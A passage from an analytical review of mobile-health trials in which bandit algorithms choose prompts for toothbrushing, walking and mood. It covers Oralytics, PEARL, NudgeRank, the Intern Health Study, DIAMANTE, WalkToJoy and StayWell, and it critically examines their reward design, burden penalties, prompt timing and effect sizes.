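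Training on $R$ can still achieve a higher total $Q$ than training on $Q$, because the charge makes up for the later effects that the bandit ignores. Trella and colleagues point to a similar result in control engineering, where a system that plans only a short way ahead can do better on its true objective by optimizing an adjusted one.

Judging by $Q$ also means burden counts only if it reduces brushing. Someone who finds the prompts irritating but brushes just as well has the same $Q$. To treat irritation as a harm in itself, the team would need to add a measure of it, such as a survey answer, to both the reward and the evaluation target.

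### Tuning the charge without data on prompts

To choose the two weights, the team needed to know how people respond to too many prompts. The 2022 design drew on two toothbrush studies, one with 32 people and one with 13. Neither study sent prompts, so the data showed only how people brush on their own, and the team had to assume both the benefit and the burden of a prompt.

Trella and colleagues built a simulated user from each of the 13 people. A statistical model determined whether the simulated user brushed at each decision point and, if so, how well. They then added an invented benefit from prompts, which was scaled to the influence of other factors such as the time of day and could not be negative.

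They simulated burden by making prompts less effective for a week whenever a good brusher's $\bar A$ rose above 0.5 or anyone's rose above 0.8. Prompts kept 80% of their effect in the mildest version, 50% in the middle version, and none in the harshest. If the person was still getting too many prompts after a week, the effect shrank further; otherwise it recovered completely.

The team ran 100 simulated trials for each pair of weights, with 72 users per trial. Having no charge gave the worst results at every level of burden, for the average user and for the user at the 25th percentile. Larger weights tended to work better when burden was more severe. The team provisionally chose 100 for both weights.

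These results are weaker evidence for the charge than they appear. The simulator reduces the effect of prompts at the same thresholds where the reward applies the charge, so we would expect the charge to help. The simulations can help choose the size of the charge if the assumptions about burden are right, but they can't show that people become less responsive at 50% or 80%, or that they recover within a week. A tougher test would use different thresholds in the simulator, or a response that fades with time in the study and never recovers.

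For the final design, the team had data from 31 people in the second toothbrush study and tested the weights in 12 simulated environments. The choice of weights made little difference. Within each environment, the best and worst weights differed by about one to three seconds of brushing quality per session.

The team also had a 35-day pilot in which nine people did receive prompts. People who had recently received more prompts tended to brush longer, which did not support a charge for burden. But the pilot also suggested that prompts reduced brushing, which Trella and colleagues call "nonsensical". They therefore put little trust in either finding, and compromised by lowering the weights to 80 and 40.

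The pilot also influenced the algorithm's starting assumptions. For a typical morning, the pilot estimates put the effect of a prompt at about −57 seconds for people who had not opened the app the day before, and about 53 seconds better, or roughly −5, for people who had. The team replaced the −57 with zero, because a prompt should not make immediate brushing worse, but kept the difference. The algorithm therefore began the main trial with a prior in which a prompt added 53 seconds for people who had opened the app, although the pilot had suggested almost no effect for them. The prior was wide enough for new data to change this.

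### What the algorithm learned in the 2023–24 trial

The main trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 and enrolled 79 people from dental clinics at the University of California, Los Angeles, for 70 days each. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) analyze 72 of them in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, because an engineering problem spoiled the data of the other seven.

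At 48% of decision points, the toothbrush recorded no brushing. When people did brush, their average score was 131, already above the recommended two minutes (120 seconds). A prompt could therefore gain more by turning a missed session into a typical one, which would add 131 points, than by lengthening a typical session, which could add at most 49 before reaching the cap.

Trella and colleagues wanted to know whether the algorithm had learned when prompts help, or whether its estimates had drifted by chance. They used a resampling method:

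1. They fitted a model of brushing to each of the 72 participants.
2. They chose one state, such as an evening decision point for someone who had been brushing poorly, and removed any effect of prompts in that state from the models.
3. They reran the whole trial 500 times with these simulated participants and recorded what the algorithm appeared to learn.
4. They compared those results with what the algorithm had learned in the real trial.

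If the real estimates look like the simulated ones, chance could explain them. The team examined 16 states and highlighted three. The algorithm learned that a prompt helps in the evening when the person had averaged about 28 seconds over the past week, had received prompts 20% of the time and had not opened the app the day before. It learned that a prompt does not help in the morning when the person had averaged about 100 seconds, had received prompts 45% of the time and had opened the app the day before. In both states, the real estimates diverged from the simulated ones. In the third state, the algorithm also seemed to have learned that prompts help, but the simulated trials produced a very similar pattern even though prompts had no real effect in them.

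So the algorithm probably did learn something, and some of it contradicted its starting assumptions. Those included a large benefit from prompting people who had opened the app the day before. But the algorithm ended up favoring prompts in a state where people had not opened the app, and not in one where they had. The two states also differ in every other respect, so comparing them doesn't show which factor mattered. The results for the 16 states are also not independent, because the algorithm estimates the benefit in all of them from the same five coefficients.

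The analysis also doesn't show how many seconds of brushing a prompt adds. It tracks the estimated benefit in $R$, after the charge, divided by the uncertainty of that estimate. Trella and colleagues left the planned test of whether prompts improve brushing to a separate analysis. Since everyone had the app, that test won't measure the effect of the whole program.

The trial probably provides little evidence about the charge for burden, because the algorithm can rarely have incurred it. Three-quarters of the time, $\bar B$ was no higher than about 100, and three-quarters of the time, $\bar A$ was no higher than about 0.45. The first charge requires $\bar B$ above 111 and $\bar A$ above 0.5 at once. If the two were unrelated, both conditions would hold at fewer than 1 in 16 decision points. Even then, the charge would apply only if the app sent another prompt. Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues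 (2026), in *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors*, found that the app sent prompts in 34% of the trial's morning and evening periods. At that rate, hardly anyone would reach the 80% needed for the second charge.

The algorithm's default probably did more to limit prompts. When it estimates that a prompt would make no difference, it sends one only about 30% of the time, much as in MiWaves. This may have protected people from burden, but it also left the team with few heavily prompted weeks in which to measure that burden.

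### Prompts that came after brushing

The app timed its prompts by the usual brushing times that participants gave at the start, and it never updated those times. Gullapalli and colleagues checked them against the toothbrush records of 69 participants. The app sent 3,319 prompts, each for a morning or evening period, and participants brushed in 1,808 of those periods. In 47.6% of the 1,808, they had brushed before the prompt arrived.

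That comes to about 860 late prompts, or a quarter of all prompts sent. They could not improve a session that was already over, but they still interrupted people. Late prompts also make the average prompt look less effective. If a timely prompt adds 20 seconds and a quarter of prompts arrive too late to add anything, the average effect is 15 seconds.

A charge for burden does not solve this problem. If the app sends half as many prompts on the same schedule, the same share of them will be late. A team that sees only a weak response might blame burden and raise the charge when the actual cause is the prompts' timing.

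Many of the other prompts were early. When people brushed after a prompt, the average delay was 2.2 hours. Gullapalli and colleagues measure timing by "coverage", the share of recorded brushing periods in which the prompt was scheduled within a given number of hours before the person brushed. With the original schedule, coverage averaged 18% for a one-hour limit, 43% for three hours and 53% for five.

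Their solution is to predict each person's next brushing time and schedule the prompt at

$$\text{prompt time}=\hat\mu-\alpha\hat\sigma,$$

where $\hat\mu$ is the predicted time, $\hat\sigma$ is the uncertainty of the prediction and $\alpha$ sets the margin of safety. Someone with a regular routine gets a prompt shortly before they usually brush, while someone with an irregular routine gets it earlier. *SigmaScheduling* (2025) had previously tested uncertainty-based scheduling on brushing times from 68 participants in the same trial.

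On the first trial's data, the new method would have raised three-hour coverage from 43% to 52%. It helped less for people whose brushing times varied widely from day to day.

Coverage is also a proxy, because a prompt sent three hours before brushing counts as a success under a three-hour limit even if the person has forgotten it by then. Moving every prompt about two hours earlier raised five-hour coverage by 11 percentage points. This makes fewer prompts late, but it also puts more time between many prompts and the brushing they are meant to influence.

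### The follow-up trial

A larger trial now under way tests whether the app's personalized coaching improves brushing. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Personalized Digital Coaching for Oral Hygiene Adherence* lists a target of 230 adults from community dental clinics in California. After a two-week run-in, everyone gets traditional oral hygiene instruction for 19 weeks, and a random half also get the coaching. Both groups use the electric toothbrush and the app, but the control group's app only collects data. If being recorded makes people brush better, it should affect both groups, so the trial can still measure what the coaching adds.

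But the new trial may not test the reward. According to the registry entry, reinforcement learning adjusts the timing, frequency and content of prompts. Gullapalli and colleagues describe a simpler system that adapts only the timing and sends a prompt with a fixed probability of 50% at each decision point. If that is how the trial works, neither $Q$ nor $C$ affects how often people get prompts. The app would also send more prompts than in the first trial. A good brusher's $\bar A$ would be above 0.5 about half the time, and at that level the earlier reward would have subtracted 80 for another prompt.

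The timing results so far cover the first 20 people to finish. Three-hour coverage was 59% with the new method and 49% with the times those people had supplied. The improvement was statistically significant only for limits of three hours or more.

The primary outcome is the change in how often and how long people brush, as recorded by the toothbrush. This is still a proxy for dental health, but the evidence that regular brushing prevents disease is much stronger than the evidence that checking in with the MiWaves app reduces cannabis use.

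## PEARL: learning which messages raise step counts

The first Oralytics trial could not show whether a learning algorithm does better than simpler ways of choosing messages, or than no messages at all. A Google trial called PEARL tested both. Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*, report that it randomized 13,463 Fitbit users in the United States between February and June 2024. They were aged 22 to 60, said they averaged fewer than 8,000 steps a day, and received no payment. For 60 days, each person was in one of four groups:

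- **Control:** no study messages.
- **Random:** one message a day, with its theme and time picked at random.
- **Fixed:** one message a day, picked by a rule based on a survey at the start.
- **Learning:** one message a day, picked by a contextual bandit.

All four groups kept the Fitbit app's ordinary notifications, which include automated reminders to be active. The trial therefore measures the effect of adding one message a day to these notifications.

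### Twelve actions and one reward

The messages have six themes, taken from a model that traces behavior to capability, opportunity and motivation. The themes are ability, planning, physical opportunity, social opportunity, perceived benefit and prioritization. A message can go out at 6 AM or 3 PM, so there are 12 possible actions. The app then picks a message on the chosen theme at random from a library of about 155 messages.

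The fixed rule favors whatever seems to hold a person back. Survey scores run from 1 to 5, and the rule subtracts each one from 5 to get a "barrier score". It then picks themes in proportion to their barrier scores. Someone who scores 2 on planning and 4 on the other five themes has barrier scores of 3 for planning and 1 for each of the others, so they get a planning message three days in eight.

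The bandit learns from a reward based on steps:

$$r=\frac{y-y_0}{y_0}.$$

Here $y$ is the number of steps in the 24 hours after the message, and $y_0$ is the person's daily average in the month before the study. The team calculated $y_0$ separately for weekdays and weekends, and for morning and afternoon messages.

Unlike the half-hour count in HeartSteps, a 24-hour step count does not reward merely moving a walk to another time of day, but it can mix the effects of two messages. If one message arrives at 3 PM and another at 6 AM the next day, the last nine hours of the first message's 24-hour count also reflect the second message.

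Dividing by $y_0$ gives more weight to less active people. An extra 1,000 steps produces a reward of 0.25 for someone who usually walks 4,000 and 0.14 for someone who usually walks 7,000. Dividing also magnifies errors in low baselines. If someone wore the tracker for only half of each day before the study and all day during it, the reward could be close to 1, as if they had doubled their walking.

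Each week, the team retrained the algorithm on all the data from the learning group. The training corrected for the app having sent some messages more often than others, as weighted analyses of micro-randomized trials do. The algorithm then used each person's age, weight, survey answers, recent steps and other data to predict which action would earn the highest reward for that person.

To keep exploring, the app sometimes ignores this recommendation and picks one of the 12 actions at random. Lee and colleagues describe this *epsilon-greedy* rule inconsistently. They define ε as the probability of a random pick and set it to 0.7 or 0.8, which would make most messages random. But they also write that a lower ε means more exploration, which is true only if ε is the probability of following the recommendation.

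### Steps after one and two months

| Group | People analyzed | Daily steps before the study | Change in month 1 | Change in month 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 1,813 | 5,660 | +390 | +289 |
| Random | 1,902 | 5,594 | +467 | +353 |
| Fixed | 2,003 | 5,615 | +440 | +354 |
| Learning | 1,993 | 5,606 | +676 | +490 |

The baselines come from the published paper. The first preprint of *A Personalized Exercise Assistant using Reinforcement Learning (PEARL)* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2025) lists baselines of about 7,200 steps in one table and an average of 5,618 elsewhere. The later version uses the lower figure throughout.

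As in the Drink Less trial, the control group improved too, by well over half as much as the learning group. Many people joined as the weather was getting better, and some may have signed up just after deciding to walk more.

The next table compares the groups. The differences come from a regression, so they do not exactly match the figures above. The confidence intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

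| Comparison | Month 1 | Month 2 (95% CI) | Prespecified as primary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning vs. control | +296 | +210 (46 to 374) | No |
| Learning vs. random | +218 | +147 (−15 to 309) | Yes |
| Learning vs. fixed | +238 | +135 (−25 to 295) | Yes |
| Random vs. control | +78 | +63 (−102 to 228) | Yes |
| Fixed vs. random | −20 | +12 (−148 to 172) | Yes |

None of the four primary comparisons, all at month 2, was statistically significant. The one significant result at month 2, the 210-step advantage over control, was a secondary comparison, although the paper's abstract presents it among the primary analyses. It is still fairly good evidence that the learning system as a whole got people to walk slightly more than they would have without study messages. There is less evidence that the learning itself helped, because the advantages over random and fixed messages were clear in month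 1 but could be due to chance in month 2.

The first-month result also suggests that the exploration rule had the algorithm choose 70% to 80% of the messages, rather than 20% to 30%. To produce an average advantage of 218 steps, each chosen message would have to add about 300 more steps than a random one at the higher share, but roughly 700 to 1,100 more at the lower share, which is much less plausible.

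It is unclear whether the effect faded as it did in HeartSteps. The advantage over control fell from 296 steps to 210, and Lee and colleagues suggest that the reward favored immediate activity over lasting habits. But their model of daily steps showed no clear trend. The estimated change in the advantage was a loss of 0.6 steps a day, with a confidence interval from a loss of 3.4 to a gain of 2.2. The interval may be too narrow, because the model treats participants as independent, while the algorithm used each person's data to choose messages for others.

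### The people missing from the analysis

The analysis includes 7,711 people, or 57% of those randomized (the paper gives 68%). It excludes people who withdrew, did not meet the entry criteria, or had fewer than seven days with at least 500 steps in any of the three months. It includes 59% of the learning group and 55% of the control group, so the two groups may no longer be fully comparable.

This imbalance probably does not explain the whole result. If the learning group kept the same kinds of people as the control group, plus the extra four in every hundred, those extra people would have to gain over 3,000 steps a day more than everyone else to create a 210-step difference. But the two groups could also have lost different kinds of people, causing a bias that can't be detected from the percentages.

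### What the algorithm chose

Compared with the random group, the learning group got 10% more messages about ability and 7% more in the afternoon. The algorithm favored messages about perceived benefit and planning in the first week and shifted to ability later. It relied most on fixed characteristics (people's step patterns before the study, their weight and their age) and less on the previous day's step count. Much of the personalization may therefore have been learning which messages suit which kinds of people, rather than responding to how someone's week was going.

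The fixed rule did no better than random choice. Physical opportunity was one of the themes it sent most often, but that theme got the lowest ratings, with 79% of rated messages getting a thumbs-up, compared with 90% for ability. People's comments suggest this was partly because the messages often assumed they had sidewalks or stairs nearby. A survey can identify a real barrier even when the library has no message that helps with it.

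### An algorithm that could not stay silent

*Evaluating PEARL* (Emir-Farinas, Seneviratne and colleagues, 2024), the trial's protocol, describes a plan to personalize the content and timing of messages, but not the decision whether to send one. All 12 of the learning algorithm's actions were messages, whereas the algorithms in HeartSteps, Oralytics and MiWaves could also send nothing.

This means PEARL's algorithm can learn that one message works better than another, but it can't learn that sending nothing would work better than both. Suppose a 6 AM planning message lowers someone's daily count by 50 steps, and the other 11 actions lower it by more. Sending nothing would be best, but the algorithm would still favor the planning message every morning.

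The omission matters because the average message seems to have done little. Random messages added an estimated 63 steps a day over control in month 2, and the data are also consistent with no effect or a small harm. Sending nothing may well have been the best choice for many people on many days. Adding that option would not have been enough to limit burden, though, because the reward, like the one in LowSalt4Life 2, includes no penalty for sending a message. The reward also doesn't account for retention, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge, so its average can hold steady while people leave.

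### Withdrawal and survey answers

The control group, which didn't get daily messages, had a higher withdrawal rate (13.5%) than the three groups that did (10.6% combined). We might expect the opposite if the messages were a burden.

That doesn't show the messages were welcome. People learned during consent that their group would affect the type of messages they received, so those who got none may have felt left out or assumed the study wasn't working. People who disliked the messages could also dismiss them or turn off notifications without withdrawing. To measure burden, the team would need to record how many people did either, or compare groups that all get messages but at different rates.

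The exit survey is also hard to interpret. The preprint reports 2,151 responses, or 28% of the people analyzed. The published version gives a total of 2,985, but its figures for the four groups add up to 2,151. About 31% of people in the message groups responded, compared with 18% of the control group.

| Group | Would recommend the messages | Rated their customization and relevance favorably |
|---|---|---|
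| Control | 49% | 11% |
| Random | 74% | 27% |
| Fixed | 71% | 25% |
| Learning | 78% | 37% |

Nearly half of the controls who responded said they would recommend messages they had never received. They may have been thinking of Fitbit's ordinary reminders, or liked the idea of encouraging a friend. A large share of the approval in the other groups could therefore have had nothing to do with the study's messages.

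The customization question is more informative because the learning group's ratings were clearly higher than the random group's. Both groups got messages from the same library, so people may have noticed that the algorithm's choices suited them better. But only a minority responded, and people who had stopped reading the messages were probably less likely to respond.

### What a step count stands for

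Steps are a better proxy for health than app use, because walking is itself a healthy behavior and a device records it. Lee and colleagues cite research linking even modest increases in daily steps to lower risks of heart disease and death. *Co-Pilot for Health* (Chiam, Lim and colleagues, 2024) reports that cardiovascular deaths begin to fall above about 2,300 steps a day, and deaths from all causes above about 4,000. Those thresholds call for some caution, because one of the two papers it cites is about deaths from all causes and the other about exercise in people over 60.

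It is harder to tell whether the gain over control, 210 steps or about two minutes of walking a day, lowers a person's risk. Long-term studies compare people who walk more with people who walk less, but illness can both reduce walking and shorten life. Adjusting for known illnesses reduces this problem but can't rule it out. Lee and colleagues argue that small gains could add up across a large population, especially if they last and come with vigorous activity. But PEARL followed people for only two months, and a step count does not distinguish a stroll from a run.

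Recorded steps can also rise without extra walking if people wear the tracker for longer. Someone who takes 6,000 steps over 15 waking hours averages 400 an hour, so wearing the tracker for an extra half hour each day would add 200 steps to the record. The trial did not measure wear time directly. Its 500-step minimum excludes days when the tracker wasn't worn, but not days when someone put it on at noon.

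A daily message could easily remind people to wear their Fitbit, which would raise their recorded steps even if they walked no more than before. That probably doesn't explain the main result, because the random and fixed groups also got daily messages and gained much less. But an algorithm that maximizes recorded steps gets the same reward for an extra step whether the message got someone to walk more or to wear the tracker longer. The team could check for this by using heart rate data to estimate wear time and comparing steps per hour worn.

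For some people, steps are the wrong target however accurately a device counts them. A wheelchair user may exercise hard and record none, and a wrist tracker can miss most of the effort in cycling or swimming. The studies that Yang and colleagues reviewed include a trial for adults with long COVID, many of whom get worse after exertion. An algorithm with PEARL's reward would count a day of necessary rest as a failure and a harmful amount of walking as a success. These people need a different goal, and sometimes an upper limit. PEARL's results provide little evidence about them, or about men, who made up about 14% of the people analyzed.

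### Singapore: messages ranked by predicted response

*NudgeRank* (Chiam, Lim and Teredesai, 2024) describes a much larger program in Singapore that used a different target. Its system chooses messages for Healthy 365, a government health app with over a million users, and ranks them by how likely a person is to open or rate them, on the theory that people have to notice a message before it can change their behavior. It sends at most one message a day, and in 30% of cases replaces the chosen message with a random one.

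*Co-Pilot for Health* reports a 12-week evaluation in 2023. The team sent messages to 84,764 randomly selected people and compared them with 84,903 similar users who got none. The people who got messages averaged 3,829 steps a day, 82 steps (2.2%) more than the 3,747 averaged by the others.

Both papers highlight a larger gain of 6.17%. That figure comes from a subgroup of 7,436 less active people who had joined the physical activity program but not a related nutrition program. *NudgeRank* presents it as the result for all 84,764 people. Both papers also describe the messages as daily, but the system sent 1.12 million in total, about 13 per person, or one every six days.

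Even the 2.2% gain may not reflect extra walking. The system recorded steps only when people opened the app to sync their tracker, and one of the messages told them to do that. If days without a sync count as zero steps, slightly more frequent syncing could produce the whole gain. Chiam and colleagues acknowledge that some activity data were missing for people who did not open the app.

They also report that people who opened more messages walked more, and interpret this as a dose response. People who opened none averaged 2,491 steps a day, while those who opened three or more averaged 4,445. But 64% of people opened none, and they walked far less than the comparison group, which averaged 3,747. If opening messages explained these differences, receiving messages and ignoring them would have to reduce walking by over 1,200 steps a day. As in the earlier trials, the people who opened more messages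 were probably more active to begin with.

### How large are the effects of JITAIs?

PEARL analyzed more people than all 37 studies in Yang and colleagues' review combined. Only four of those studies reported enough data to pool their effects on steps. The pooled gain was 534 steps a day, with a confidence interval from a loss of 79 to a gain of 1,147. Individual results ranged from the small loss in the Dutch trial to a gain of 1,327. Yang and colleagues present the pooled figure only as an illustration. They saw signs of larger effects in people with chronic diseases, but the evidence there is also thin. *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions to Reduce Sedentary Behavior and Promote Physical Activity* reviewed 14 studies in that group, and only seven measured activity objectively.

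Hedges' *g* divides the difference between two groups by the standard deviation, so that studies with different outcomes can be compared. An early review, *Just-in-the-Moment Adaptive Interventions (JITAI)*, found a *g* of 0.89 compared with other treatments and 1.65 compared with a waiting list. In PEARL, where daily steps had a standard deviation of about 2,070 in month 2, a *g* of 0.89 would be over 1,800 steps a day. PEARL's gain over control was a *g* of about 0.1, and Singapore's was about 0.02. The review also covered outcomes other than activity, but small early studies often overestimate effects, partly because striking results are easier to publish.

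Newer trials of mental health apps also show small effects. *Effectiveness of just-in-time adaptive interventions for improving mental health and psychological well-being* (von Lützow, Neuendorf and Scherr, 2025) combined 22 studies and found a *g* of 0.15 (95% CI 0.05 to 0.26). Most of the interventions in the review were simpler than a JITAI and did not adapt their support to the person's current state.

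They also report a much larger effect of 0.65 at follow-ups between one and six months, and conclude that the benefits last. But that figure comes from comparing people who had the intervention with their own scores at the start, with no control group, so it is much weaker evidence than the 0.15.

The pooled effect was 0.21 for symptoms of depression and anxiety, and 0.03 for psychological wellbeing (feeling good and functioning well), where the confidence interval ran from −0.19 to 0.25. The difference could be due to chance. The wellbeing estimate comes from only eight studies with 582 people, so a benefit as large as the one for symptoms remains possible.

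## The Intern Health Study and DIAMANTE: measuring mood as well as activity

Steps, brushing and app use are easy to record, but they don't show how a person feels. Researchers have to ask, and different questions measure different things. *Momentary mood* is how someone feels now or today, while *life satisfaction* is their judgment of their life as a whole. Symptom scales measure signs of a disorder such as depression, and measures of functioning assess how well someone manages at work, at home and with other people. A new doctor coming off a night shift may be in a terrible mood, yet be satisfied with her life and good at her job.

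Participants in four trials of phone messages reported how they felt. The Intern Health Study followed doctors in their first year of training, and DIAMANTE followed people with diabetes and depressive symptoms. StayWell recruited adults interested in mental health, mostly through social media, and WalkToJoy recruited people aged 40 and over who wanted to walk more.

| Instrument | What it asks | What it captures | Trials |
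|---|---|---|---|
| Daily or weekly mood rating | How good or bad the person's mood is (today, right now or over the past week) | Current or recent mood | Intern Health Study, StayWell, DIAMANTE |
| PHQ-8 or PHQ-9 | How often the person had each of eight or nine symptoms in the past two weeks | Symptoms of depression | Intern Health Study, StayWell, DIAMANTE |
| GAD-7 | The same for seven other symptoms | Symptoms of anxiety | StayWell |
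| Attitude scale | Whether walking is pleasant, enjoyable and interesting | Feelings about one activity | WalkToJoy |

PHQ-8 scores run from 0 to 24, and 10 is the usual cutoff for moderate depression. A score of 0 means someone has no symptoms, which is not the same as being happy. Physical illnesses such as diabetes can also raise the score by causing tiredness, which is one of the eight symptoms.

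None of the four trials has life satisfaction or functioning as a main outcome. Adding a measure of functioning would not take long. For example, *Screening Depression and Related Conditions via Text Messaging Versus Interview Assessment*, a study protocol for patients with diabetes, pairs the PHQ-8 with a three-question scale of disability in daily life.

### More steps and sleep, slightly lower mood

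*Assessing Real-Time Moderation for Developing Adaptive Mobile Health Interventions for Medical Interns* (NeCamp, Sen and colleagues, 2020) reports a micro-randomized trial of 1,565 interns. Depression is several times as common among interns as in the general population. Each week for 26 weeks, the researchers randomly assigned each intern to receive notifications about mood, activity or sleep, or no notifications. In weeks with notifications, the app sent one on about half the days. The researchers randomized by week because busy interns might not respond to a single notification, and because they wanted to measure changes that last for days.

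Some notifications were tips, such as "Treat yourself to your favorite meal." Others were facts from data, such as that the average intern's mood drops by 7.5% once the year begins. A Fitbit recorded steps and sleep, and interns rated their mood each evening by answering a single question. The team chose this over the PHQ-9 because a longer questionnaire takes more time and might get fewer answers.

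On average, activity notifications slightly increased steps, and sleep notifications slightly increased sleep, but notifications in general slightly lowered mood. The notifications had no detectable effect on long-term depression scores. If the team had measured only steps and sleep, the notifications would have looked like a modest success.

### Did notifications help the interns who were struggling?

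NeCamp and colleagues then checked whether the effect depended on how the previous week had gone.

| Notifications | Outcome | Effect after a poor week | Effect after a good week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | Mood | 0.19 points higher (previous average 3) | 0.12 points lower (previous average 9) |
| Activity | Daily steps | 165 more (previous average 5,625) | 60 fewer (previous average 12,100) |
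| Sleep | Nightly sleep | 8 minutes more (previous average 5 hours) | 5 minutes less (previous average 8 hours) |

The trial compared weeks with and without notifications that followed equally bad weeks. People tend to feel better after an unusually bad week whatever an app does, but this rebound affects both kinds of week, so it can't explain the pattern.

The apparent harm after good weeks is less certain, because these figures come from fitting straight lines to the data. A more flexible analysis suggested that the effect on steps and sleep levels off near zero instead of becoming negative. The result for steps also depended on how the team filled in missing data. The harm to mood is more believable because the average effect on mood was negative, so if notifications improved mood after bad weeks, they must have lowered it after some other weeks.

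So notifications probably helped mood a little after bad weeks, and probably harmed it slightly after good ones. But few weeks were bad enough for the benefit to matter. Weekly mood averaged 7.2 with a standard deviation of 1.4, so a week at 3 is about three standard deviations below average. After a more ordinary bad week at 5.5, the line predicts a gain of only 0.06 points.

NeCamp and colleagues suggest sending notifications only after weeks when mood averaged below 7. If weekly mood followed a bell curve, that rule would raise average mood by about 0.02 points compared with never sending anything. The trial provided good evidence that timing matters, but very little benefit from timing these messages well.

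It is unclear why a notification would lower a good mood. NeCamp and colleagues suggest that advice on improving may frustrate someone who is already doing well. Activity and sleep notifications had much the same effect on mood as mood notifications, so the gloomy fact about interns' mood can't be the whole explanation.

These results also show that two reasonable rewards can conflict. For an intern who averaged 5,625 steps a day and a mood of 9 last week, the estimates predict that a week of activity notifications would add 165 steps a day and lower mood by 0.14 points. An algorithm rewarded for steps would therefore send notifications that one rewarded for mood would withhold.

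A later trial of 1,779 interns, *Effectiveness of gamified team competition as mHealth intervention for medical interns*, found that team competitions added 106 steps a day but did not detectably change sleep. It measured steps and sleep because both may help interns cope with stress and improve their wellbeing. Given the 2018 results, that link needs testing with a measure of how the interns feel.

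### DIAMANTE: a faster rise in steps

DIAMANTE tested whether a learning algorithm could get people with diabetes and depressive symptoms to walk more. An earlier six-week trial had tested the app with students. Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning*, analyze 168 patients, each followed for 24 weeks in one of three groups:

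- **Control:** a weekly text asking about mood.
- **Random:** the weekly text, plus up to two randomly chosen messages a day, one with feedback on steps and one with encouragement.
- **Learning:** the same kinds of messages, with the categories and timing chosen by a contextual bandit that used Thompson sampling.

The bandit's reward was the number of steps people took the next day. Unlike PEARL's algorithm, it could also choose to send nothing.

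The team fitted a straight line to each group's daily steps. The last two columns below follow from those lines.

| Group | Daily steps at the start | Change per day | Daily steps at the end | Average over the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 3,480 | +0.81 | 3,616 | 3,548 |
| Random | 3,698 | +0.35 | 3,757 | 3,727 |
| Learning | 3,197 | +3.61 | 3,803 | 3,500 |

The learning group's daily count rose by 606 steps, or 19%, significantly faster than in the other groups. But it started lowest and ended only about 50 steps above the random group. Over the whole trial, it averaged fewer steps than either other group.

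The gap at the start could easily be chance, but it makes the gain hard to interpret. If the learning group happened to include more people who were temporarily inactive, perhaps because of an illness or a pandemic lockdown, their steps would have risen without the algorithm. The confidence interval for the daily gain (2.45 to 4.78 steps) is probably also too narrow, because the model gives each person their own starting level but assumes everyone in a group changes at the same rate.

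The algorithm also sent more messages, about 1.85 a day compared with 1.56 in the random group. It skipped the feedback message 6% of the time and the encouragement 9% of the time, compared with 20% and 24% in the random group. Any benefit could therefore come from the number of messages as well as from better choices. Among the patients recruited online, who made up more than 60% of the sample, the learning group's steps did not rise significantly faster than the other groups'.

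### No reported result for depression

The team planned to test whether the messages also reduced depression. The trial protocol, *An mHealth app using machine learning to increase physical activity in diabetes and depression* (Aguilera, Figueroa and colleagues, 2020), lists the PHQ-8, a depression questionnaire, at the start and after six months. In their final grant report, *Diabetes and Depression Text Messaging Intervention (DIAMANTE)* (2022), Aguilera and Lyles predicted that depression scores would improve most in the learning group.

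The main results paper reports the PHQ-8 only at the start, when the average was 10.9. So DIAMANTE found a faster rise in steps, but the paper doesn't report whether depression changed. Later PHQ-8 scores probably exist, because *The Impact of an Adaptive mHealth Intervention on Improving Patient-Provider Health Care Communication* (Leng, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues, 2025) uses surveys that 156 participants completed at the start and again later. It compares how patients rated communication with their doctors and reports no significant difference between the groups.

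Even a full analysis of depression might be inconclusive. If changes in people's scores vary as much as they did in StayWell, a comparison between groups of about 52 would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were about 2.7 points or more, which is a large effect to expect from text messages about walking.

### WalkToJoy: better attitudes, but not clearly more walking

An earlier trial gives some idea of how ADAPT's reward, a weekly score of how people feel about being active, might behave. Choi, Hung and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Affective Associations With Physical Activity via a Message-Based mHealth Intervention (WalkToJoy)*, sent 49 adults about one walking suggestion a day. For a random half, the suggestion came with an animated picture of a cute animal, meant to link walking with a good feeling. Some people also got messages about the pleasant side of walking,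 or weekly prompts to plan a more enjoyable walk.

After six weeks, attitudes toward walking had improved by 0.55 points on a seven-point scale (95% CI 0.28 to 0.82). Daily steps had risen by only 80, not a statistically significant change (P = .79). The P value implies a confidence interval from roughly 520 fewer steps to 680 more, so a worthwhile gain remains possible. Choi and colleagues found a gain of 506 steps when they averaged the last three weeks (P = .07), but they chose that comparison after looking at the data.

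It is hard to attribute the improvement in attitudes to the messages, because everyone got walking suggestions and there was no untreated group. Participants also rated walking every week for a program called WalkToJoy, so they could guess which answer the researchers hoped to see.

The trial did randomize the animal pictures, and people who got them averaged 1,834 more steps a day than people who got the same text alone. That estimate is probably far too high. It is more than three times the pooled effect in Yang and colleagues' review, its standard error was 1,092 steps, and the reported P value of .05 comes from a one-sided test. For the estimate to be right, with an overall gain of only 80 steps and groups of equal size, people with pictures would have had to gain about 1,000 steps while people without them lost more than 800. The pictures also had little effect on attitudes, which they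 were designed to change (0.10 points, P = .37).

### StayWell: an algorithm rewarded for mood

StayWell rewarded its algorithm for mood directly. *Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning* (Arévalo Avalos, Rosales and colleagues, 2025) reports StayWell's 60-day trial of 1,121 adults. Every day, participants got a text asking them to rate their mood from 1 to 9. A control group got only this question and related reminders and feedback. Two other groups also got tips based on psychological therapy, such as breaking a task into smaller steps. One of these groups got random tips. For the other, the algorithm chose the type of tip (or no tip) and the time of day that it predicted would lead to the highest mood rating.

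| Group | Change in PHQ-8 (depression) | Change in GAD-7 (anxiety) | Mood questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | −2.66 | −2.18 | 81% |
| Random | −2.50 | −2.10 | 76% |
| Learning | −3.14 | −2.94 | 74% |

Symptoms fell by about a quarter overall, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant (P = .23 for depression and .053 for anxiety). On depression, the learning group did about half a point better than the control group, with a confidence interval from 0.3 points worse to 1.2 points better.

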